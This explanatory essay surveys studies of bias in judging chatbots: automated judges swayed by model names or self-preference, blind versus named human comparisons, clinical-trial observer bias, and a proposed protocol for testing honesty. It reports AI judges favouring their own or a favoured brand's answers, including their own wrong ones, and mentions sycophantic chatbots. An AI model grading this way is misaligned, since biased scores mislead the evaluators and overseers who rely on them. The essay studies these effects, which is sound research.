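Automated judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap and fast. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, collected 10,944 scores from three leading models for about $36, a third of a cent each, whereas Surge AI's 850 comparisons took people 750 hours. Automated judges also assess safety. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool that generates test scenarios for one kind of behaviour and measures how often it occurs. Its results correlate strongly with their own hand-labelled judgments. According to Anthropic, testing 16 models with it for four behaviours,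 including sycophancy towards delusions, took only a few days.

An automated judge can give an answer a higher score because of the model name attached to it, or because the judging model also wrote it, which researchers call self-preference. Neither bias is loyalty in the human sense, since the judge has no subscription to defend or long habit of using a product. Saying that a judge "favours" a model means only that its scores for that model are higher than they should be.

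### Swapping the names of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write a short blog post on each of ten topics. Each model then judged all 30 posts four times, once without model names, once with the true names, and twice with the names swapped in different ways. The models picked the best post on each topic and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

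The name "Claude" generally helped a post and "Gemini" hurt it, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini chose its own posts 45 percent of the time without names, 11 percent under its own name and 51 percent under Claude's. Claude's choices also depended on the names:

| Name on Claude's posts | How often Claude chose them |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Claude | 60.0% |
| ChatGPT | 54.2% |
| Gemini | 18.5% |

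In the first name swap, Claude's posts carried ChatGPT's name and Gemini's carried Claude's, yet Claude still chose the posts it had written more than half the time. This result doesn't fit Saraf and colleagues' statement that the judges favoured whatever they took to be their own work. A reputation that all three models had picked up from their training data would better explain the results for Gemini. If that is the cause, replacing voters with a model could bring back some of the fans' opinions.

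ChatGPT's posts carried Claude's name in the same round, so the 18.5 percent isn't purely a penalty for the name "Gemini" either. With only ten topics and no reported significance tests, the exact figures deserve little weight.

The names moved the choices by up to 50 percentage points but the ratings by no more than 12. This difference would be expected when the posts are close in quality. If a judge rates three posts 8.5, 8.4 and 8.4, adding 0.2 to one of the lower scores hardly changes the rating but changes the winner.

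*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a test in which the same model wrote both summaries, so neither had an advantage in style. Labelling one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software shifted 29 to 51 percent of verdicts towards the favoured label, depending on the judge.

### Telling a judge which answers are its own

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested how judges react to being told that a text is their own. It used no brand names, because judges might also react to a brand's reputation. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The list supplied all the wording, so the selections contained no trace of a model's writing style.

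The same ten models then scored selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. A label described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, whichever model had actually made the selection. Compared with their scores without labels, six of the ten judges scored "own" selections higher and "other" selections lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the "own" scores, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the "other" ones.

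The effect was smaller in a follow-up with full research proposals, at 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label lowered the proposals' feasibility scores, so it doesn't improve every rating.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed the judge's identity instead of the label on the work. They used GPT-4o through the API, where no default instruction identifies it as ChatGPT. When asked to match the names "GPT" and "Gemini" to good and bad words, it showed no clear preference. After they told it in one line that it was ChatGPT, 94 percent of its answers favoured GPT, compared with 0.2 percent after they told it that it was Gemini.

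In another experiment, the researchers posed as a hospital representative and asked for safety ratings of a medical chatbot. Only the model behind the chatbot and GPT-4o's supposed identity varied:

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Safety of a chatbot using GPT | Safety of a chatbot using Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| It is ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| It is Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

These ratings are close to informal safety assessments, because GPT-4o had a description of the chatbot and no test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent. It didn't rate the Gemini chatbot as safer even under its true identity, though a false identity lowered that chatbot's rating further.

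Lehr and colleagues say their results don't imply that the models are sentient. They also argue that the models weren't just playing a role, because instructions to be "neutral and unbiased" made little difference. But a model playing a role could follow both instructions by writing what a supposedly neutral ChatGPT would write. Either way, one sentence reversed the preference, so it is very different from the lasting attachment of GPT-4o's supporters.

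### Smaller average effects in newer models

In October 2026, Popov had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four documents he had written, changing only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Most average effects were no larger than 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10. Compared with rivals' names, a judge's own name lowered the score by 0.04 points for GPT and 0.10 for Claude, and raised it by 0.05 for Gemini.

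The averages are small because larger effects in opposite directions cancel out. Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but a book extract 0.56 points lower. An evaluator who tested the judge on many documents could conclude that names hardly mattered, even though individual authors gained or lost more than half a point.

Anthropic has checked for a similar bias in its own models, which matters because companies use such models to grade transcripts for safety. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written the transcripts. The bias was larger in Haiku 4.5, an earlier model. These results suggest that the name effect has shrunk, though nobody seems to have repeated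 Saraf's experiment on the new models. A small bias is also harder to see when a model scores one document at a time than when it chooses a winner.

### Eight judges and 200 medical questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hiding models' names makes automated judges fair, as it should if names are the main problem. It used questions that American doctors had asked during their work. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, including its own.

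A model might rank its own answer first because it is the best. The researchers therefore compared the rank that an answer got from its own model with the average rank it got from the other seven:

bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own model

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is two positions. The answer's quality can't explain the difference, because every judge ranks the same text.

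Over 200 questions, judges placed their own answers an average of 1.24 positions higher when names were hidden and 1.15 positions higher when names were shown. Showing the names reduced the bias by 0.094 positions, or about 8 percent, and the researchers don't know why.

Judges varied widely around this average. On the full set of 620 questions, with names hidden, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about position 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The smaller Qwen model's bias was only 0.32 positions, and careless ranking could account for some of that. The other judges put its answers near the bottom, so random errors in its own rankings would tend to move them up.

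This experiment doesn't contradict Saraf's finding about the name "Claude", because the measure can't detect a name's effect when it is the same for every judge. Suppose that, with names hidden, Claude ranks its own answer second and the others rank it third. If seeing the name moves the answer up one place in every judge's ranking, Claude ranks it first and the others rank it second. The measured bias is still one position, even though the ranking of the models has changed. Ansari and colleagues also showed only true names, so they couldn't separate the effect of a name from the effect of the answers that went with it.

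The study shows that hiding names leaves most of this kind of self-preference in place. It can't show whose ranking was right, because doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle have judged its own answers better than the other seven models did.

### How style and shared mistakes replace the name

Ansari and colleagues suspect that the judges responded to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning, but they didn't test this. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested it using questions with known correct answers about long reading passages. When a judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, the judge was more likely to choose its own if it could identify which answer it had written.

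Replacing just two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less able to identify the answer as its own and less likely to favor it. The same replacements had less effect on judges comparing other models' answers, so the new words hadn't simply made the answer worse. This resembles identity leakage on Arena, where human voters can tell which model wrote an answer.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite the rival's answer in the judge's own style. This increased the bias, although they had expected it to fall further. Once the styles matched, the judge tended to pick the answer it agreed with, which was its own wrong one.

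That result matters most for judging honesty. If the café owner's chatbot overlooked the missing rent, the same model may overlook it again when it judges the answer. It would then score "careful and realistic" above a rival's warning, even if neither answer was named and it didn't recognise its own style. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that judges wrongly favoured their own answers particularly on questions they were bad at answering.

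Some of this may not be self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct, and will then choose its own wrong one fairly often by chance. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer just as often, it isn't favouring itself.

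In one test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3 percent of the vote, but only 6.5 points remained after the correction. Across four earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. Chae found a similar pattern. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

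So the term "self-preference" probably exaggerates how much these judges favour answers because they wrote them. This should only slightly reassure evaluators, because a judge that can't recognise a wrong answer is unreliable whether or not it wrote the answer.

### Comparing people and automated judges

Label swaps are easy to run on language models, which makes them an attractive way to predict how people react. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models on the same answers to health questions, labelled as written by a human or generated by AI. Forty people trusted the answers slightly more under the "human" label, at 3.80 out of 5 compared with 3.67. All eight language models showed a difference in the same direction. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the text when it was labelled "AI", possibly because they were checking it more carefully.

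Agreement on the direction doesn't mean agreement on the size. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed people and models two versions of a story, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given literary style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version:

| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
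|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. An estimate of the human effect based on the models would therefore have been about 2.5 times the actual figure.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found the opposite. They asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People gave the faulty comments 3.35 out of 5 when they were labeled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written. The models' ratings hardly changed. One possible reason is that a fallacy can be identified from the text, while a judgment of literary style is more open to influence from the label. The difference may also be due to the two studies using different models.

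An experiment on automated judges can therefore suggest what to test on people, but it can't replace testing them. It is even less informative about loyalty to a product, because all three comparisons used the labels "human" and "AI" rather than the names of rival chatbots, and none of the models had a long history of using one. Human experiments with misleading product descriptions are a better guide to the café owner's judgment.

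## Other designs for blinding and choosing raters

Evaluators who ask people about a chatbot must decide whom to ask and what to show them. Most everyday comparisons show raters the product names. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, also showed the names, but they had official solutions to check the ratings against.

Twenty-four undergraduates who were taking or had recently taken a digital logic course used a comparison site called EduArena to compare answers to ten circuit problems, such as working out the order in which a counter steps through its states. The answers came from GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Haiku and Gemini 3 Pro. The students chose which two models to compare and knew which was which. For each problem, they said which answer they preferred and which they thought was correct, and they could also choose "both" or "none".

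No model matched the official solution on any of the first seven problems, but the students called a wrong answer correct in 68 percent of their judgments on those problems. Across all ten problems, they most often named GPT as correct, although it solved two and Gemini solved three.

### Why EduArena can't measure the effect of names

Thota and colleagues left the names visible to capture the influence of brand recognition on trust. But without a blind group for comparison, the 68 percent figure is little use for measuring that influence. If students who saw no names had also called wrong answers correct 68 percent of the time, the names would have made no difference on average. If the blind figure had been 50 percent, the names would account for 18 percentage points. The names might even have made students more careful, in which case the blind figure would have been higher than 68 percent.

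Brand isn't needed to explain the result. The problems were hard, the explanations were fluent, and the only way to check an answer was to trace the circuit by hand.

The students also chose which models to compare, and Thota and colleagues report the total votes for each model, so a model that more students picked had more chances to collect votes. Suppose that on one problem 20 students include GPT in their pair, 16 include Claude and 12 include Gemini. If they all vote by tossing a coin, GPT gets about ten votes, Claude eight and Gemini six, which is the same order as the real totals.

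Some of the 68 percent may not be students' mistakes. In problems 6 and 7, the models designed circuits that divided a frequency by five and by six, as the problems asked, but ignored the required wiring. The grader marked these answers wrong, but a student who called them correct was partly right. In a follow-up chat about problem 1, Gemini responded that the diagram didn't determine the timing that the official answer assumed. If so, the answer key was incomplete. The grader was an AI system, Perplexity, and the study's sponsor, Turing, supplied the EduArena platform.

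According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, an overview of medical practice, no analysis can reliably correct for missing blinding afterwards, but a small change to this study's design would have helped. The students could have chosen their two models as before, and the site could then have hidden which was which from a random half of the students. Both halves would have compared models they had picked themselves, so any difference between the halves would have come from seeing the names. But with 24 students and seven problems, each half would have made only about 84 judgments, enough to detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

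### Recruiting raters by age, ethnicity and politics

The results of a blind comparison also depend on who takes part. When Scale AI launched its own ranking, SEAL Showdown, it complained that the operators of other leaderboards typically know little about their voters. Prolific, the survey site that supplied participants for many of the experiments on chatbots, recruits raters by demographic group for its own blind comparison, HUMAINE.

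For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They recruited participants in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data.

Each person saw two models labelled only "Model A" and "Model B", picked a topic and sent every message to both at once. They had to write at least three messages. Afterwards they chose a winner, or a tie, on five questions: reasoning and task performance; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; trust, ethics and safety; and which model was better overall.

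Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but the order below it depended on who was voting. On average, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

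Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so chance must have moved some of them up or down. But chance should have affected the rankings by political and ethnic group too, so the larger shifts with age look real. Since nobody saw the models' names, the differences probably come from taste, or from older and younger people asking about different things. A blind site with mostly young visitors will therefore produce a ranking that suits young people, however many votes it collects.

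OpenAI's best model came eighth in HUMAINE's blind vote, although BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users* reports that ChatGPT accounted for 48 percent of all chatbot use. This gap doesn't measure the effect of ChatGPT's name, because HUMAINE had no named votes to compare with the blind ones, and people also choose ChatGPT for its features or price, or because they already have an account.

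HUMAINE provides little evidence about loyalty either, because Petrova and colleagues didn't group raters by the chatbot they normally use. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses a larger version of the data, with 174,000 votes on 33 models, and lists age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation among the details recorded about each voter. Also asking voters which chatbot they usually use would show whether ChatGPT's regular users pick OpenAI's models even when they can't see the name.

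Scale AI might be able to tell which models its raters normally use without asking them. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat app in which registered users talk to whichever model they like and can switch at any time. The app occasionally offers them a comparison of two responses, and Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* confirms that users don't know which model wrote which. They can decline only before they see the responses. If they could decline afterwards, they might skip close calls or any comparison in which neither response sounded like their favourite model. The drawback is that these votes interrupt an existing chat, where Arena found that users lean towards the company whose model they have been talking to.

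### Most raters saw no difference in trust

In HUMAINE, raters called 65 percent of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10 percent a tie on the overall winner. So in at least 55 of every 100 comparisons, the rater preferred one model overall but saw no difference between the two on trust, ethics and safety. When an arena records only the overall winner, no one can tell those votes apart from the ones in which trust mattered.

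Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models really were similar or ordinary conversations rarely reveal such differences. The topics support the second explanation, since about 72 percent of the conversations were requests for information. The most common subject after health was sport, and a user who asks two chatbots about a recent match will seldom learn which of them would lie to her.

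People may also have trouble rating honesty separately from a chatbot's other qualities. In a pilot study, 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 qualities, including accuracy, transparency and helpfulness. Their ratings of how well a chatbot did its task and how well it reasoned were statistically indistinguishable. Their ratings of trust and safety were somewhat more distinct, but still rose and fell with their ratings of general performance. Answers to a survey question about honesty may therefore partly reflect how well people think the chatbot performs overall.

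### What medical trials show about blinding

Medicine has studied the value of blinding for much longer. In many clinical trials, an assessor has to judge, for example, whether a wound has healed. If she knows which patients received the new treatment and hopes it works, she may see healing that isn't there.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials in which two assessors judged essentially the same patients, but only one knew who had received the treatment. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit, as measured by the odds ratio, by 36 percent on average. The odds ratio is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio favors the treatment.

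It takes very few misjudged patients to produce a bias of that kind. Suppose a trial has 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, and a blind assessor counts 30 failures in the first group and 40 in the second:

(30 / 70) / (40 / 60) = 0.64

An assessor who knows the treatment counts six of the 30 failures as successes:

(24 / 76) / (40 / 60) = 0.47

The odds ratio is 26 percent lower, although the two assessors disagree about only 3 percent of the patients. In the real trials, too, changing the verdict on a median of 3 percent of patients would have removed the bias. Loyal raters of chatbots wouldn't have to be wrong often to distort a ranking either. If 3 percent of all votes between two equal models moved from one to the other, the winner would have 53 percent of the votes and lead by about 21 points on Arena's scale.

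A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covered 16 trials in which assessors scored outcomes such as the depth of facial wrinkles. Assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received exaggerated its effect by 68 percent, though the true figure could be anywhere from 14 to 230 percent.

Surprisingly, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, found no average difference in estimated effects between trials with and without blind assessors, even though Hróbjartsson was a co-author. In 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio comparing these effects was 1.01, where 1 means no difference and anything lower means that unblinded trials exaggerate.

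Both findings can be right, because they rest on different comparisons. Hróbjartsson's reviews compared two judgments of the same patients. MetaBLIND compared separate trials of similar treatments, and those trials differ in more than their blinding. Trials under everyday conditions, for instance, may use blinding less often and show smaller benefits. If unblinded assessors exaggerate an effect by a tenth and everyday conditions shrink it by about as much, the blinded and unblinded trials will seem to agree. Moustgaard and colleagues add that some assessors in supposedly blinded trials may have discovered which treatment patients received, and that reviewers may be more willing to combine blinded and unblinded trials when their results already match.

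Individual trials can also differ widely from the average. Many assessors have no stake in the result, and some may favour the older treatment. Across Hróbjartsson's 21 trials the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, which is why he and his colleagues advise against using 36 percent as a standard correction. The margins of error for the 2012 review and MetaBLIND also overlap, since the first is consistent with an average exaggeration as small as 4 percent and the second with one as large as 14 percent.

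Other reviews mostly support the findings from comparisons of the same patients. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also found negligible differences between trials but clear exaggeration of subjective outcomes within them. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence from within trials as more certain. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 studies and concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors overestimate subjective effects. By contrast, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no average difference in reports of side effects across 858 trials, but it again compared one trial with another.

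The largest bias in Wang's review came from patients who knew their treatment and reported on their own symptoms. The ratio was 0.36 for them and 0.69 for assessors, although the evidence for patients was less certain. The café owner is more like those patients than like an outside assessor, because she is describing her own experience of something she chose.

Comparing a chatbot site that shows names with one that hides them would repeat MetaBLIND's difficulty, since the visitors, questions and models would all differ. A better test would use the same answers and the same pool of raters, with the names each rater sees assigned at random.

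### A protocol for judging honesty

A test of two chatbots, A and B, could work like this:

1. The researchers write questions with known answers, including some where flattery is tempting, such as a budget that leaves out two months' rent. Two experts agree on the answer key before anyone rates anything.
2. They collect one answer to each question from each chatbot and delete any mention of the model or its maker.
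3. They recruit regular users of A, regular users of B and people who use neither. A week before the test, among questions about other products, they ask these people which chatbots they use and how attached they are to them.
4. Each rater sees pairs of answers in random order, with the names hidden, true or swapped at random. Nobody sees the same answer twice.
5. For each pair, the rater says which answer they like better and, separately, which is more accurate. They can answer "can't tell", and they mark any errors they find.
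6. At the end, raters who saw no names guess which chatbot wrote each answer.

Saraf and colleagues used the same three naming conditions with automated judges. Swapping the names lets researchers calculate how much the name affects the ratings. With human raters, it also involves deception, so researchers would have to tell them about the swap afterwards. They should ask who noticed it but keep those raters in the main analysis, because the people most likely to notice are regular users who know their chatbot's style.

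Grouping raters by the product they use lets researchers test for loyalty as well as for the effect of a product's name. Suppose users of product A overlook 50 percent of the known errors in answers labelled A and 38 percent in answers labelled B, while people who use neither product overlook 44 and 42 percent. The gap between the labels is 12 points for A's users and two points for the others. The ten-point difference could reflect attachment to A. It could also reflect experience, since a busy person may sensibly check a source less closely if it has usually been right. The answer key can show that A's users missed more errors, but not whether they were wrong to check less closely.

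Guesses about the hidden names give a rough measure of identity leakage. With two possible chatbots, a rater who recognises the style in a share r of cases and otherwise guesses at random will be right in a share c of cases:

c = r + (1 − r) / 2, so r = 2c − 1

If A's users are right 65 percent of the time, they recognise their chatbot about 30 percent of the time. In an arena where 20 percent of voters were loyal to A and recognised it that often, A would get 53 percent of the votes against an equal rival. Raters shouldn't guess before they vote, because guessing would make them think about brands. But if they guess afterwards, someone who liked an answer may assume that it came from her favourite. A separate group of regular users who only guess would give a less biased figure.

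Scoring preference and accuracy separately matters because raters may call the answer they like accurate. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A's answers and 58 percent think them more accurate, but the key shows that the two chatbots make the same number of errors. The 58 percent then measures perceived honesty, and the 8-point gap from an even split is the raters' mistake. A single score would have hidden this. Planting known errors should also reduce ties, because raters have something to find.

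None of this detects sycophancy. To test for it, the researchers could repeat Naveed and Fain's test with budgets, checking whether the feedback on a budget changes when the user claims to have written it. If a language model does the marking, it shouldn't come from either chatbot's maker, since Ansari and colleagues found that most self-preference remains when names are hidden.

### How many votes the test needs

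Suppose the researchers want to know whether a 55 percent share of blind votes is a real lead or a fluke. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, which gives the figure 1.96 in the formula, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real lead of that size, which gives 0.84:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 votes

Finding out whether names matter takes more. If A gets 50 percent of blind votes and 55 percent of named ones, chance affects both figures, and each group needs about twice as many votes:

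n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 votes per group

That makes 3,120 votes in total, four times as many as the first test.

Swapping the names can considerably reduce the number of votes needed. If A's name on A's answers adds five points to A's share of the vote, and B's name on those answers subtracts five, A gets 55 percent with true names and 45 percent with swapped ones. Detecting that ten-point gap takes only about 390 votes per group. The reduction depends on the two effects being about equal in size, which nobody can know beforehand.

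Testing for loyalty takes even more votes. Suppose swapping the names moves A's share by 20 points among its own users and by ten points among people who use neither product. Detecting the ten-point difference between those shifts takes about 760 votes in each of four groups (users and non-users, with true and swapped names), or just over 3,000 in total.

These figures assume that every vote is decisive and independent. If raters called 65 percent of comparisons a tie, as they did on trust in HUMAINE, 780 decisive votes would require about 2,230 comparisons. Repeated votes from one person also provide less information than the same number of votes from different people. If each rater votes ten times and those votes correlate at 0.1, the required number of votes rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 2,960 votes instead of 1,560, but they come from only 296 people,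 who may be easier to find than 1,560 regular users of a small chatbot.

The cost is modest. HUMAINE's raters earned £9 an hour and took about 15 minutes per comparison, so each comparison cost about £2.25. At that rate, 3,120 comparisons would cost about £7,000 before the recruiting site's fees.

### What each design removes, leaves and adds

| Design | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves | Bias it can add |
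|---|---|---|---|
| Named comparison of models the raters choose | None of those listed here | Name effect, style preference | Extra votes for models that many raters choose |
| Blind arena with volunteers | Most of the name effect | Identity leakage, style preference | Too much weight for enthusiasts |
| Blind comparison with recruited raters | Most of the name effect, the extra weight of enthusiasts | Identity leakage, style preference | Haste among paid raters |
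| Blind votes during people's own chats | Most of the name effect, artificial questions | Identity leakage, style preference | A pull towards the company already in the chat |
| Style control | Effects of length and formatting | Identity leakage, unmeasured features of style | A penalty for length that improves an answer |
| Label swap | Confusion of the name with the answers | Style preference | Suspicion when a name doesn't fit the style |
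| Automated judge without names | Raters' loyalty | Preference for certain styles | Self-preference, mistakes the judge shares with the model |
| Answer key | Credit for pleasant but false answers | Omissions and opinions outside the key | Errors in the key, a narrow choice of questions |

Combining designs helps only if one removes a bias that another leaves. Scoring responses against an answer key deals with both raters' style preferences and their ability to tell which product wrote a response, but only for questions that have definite answers.

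A team that only wants to know which of two chatbots makes fewer false statements can therefore save the £7,000 if it has a sound answer key, because it can count the errors itself. A team needs raters to find out how far people's impressions differ from that count, and to judge things that no key covers, such as whether a warning about missing rent was clear enough for the café owner to act on.
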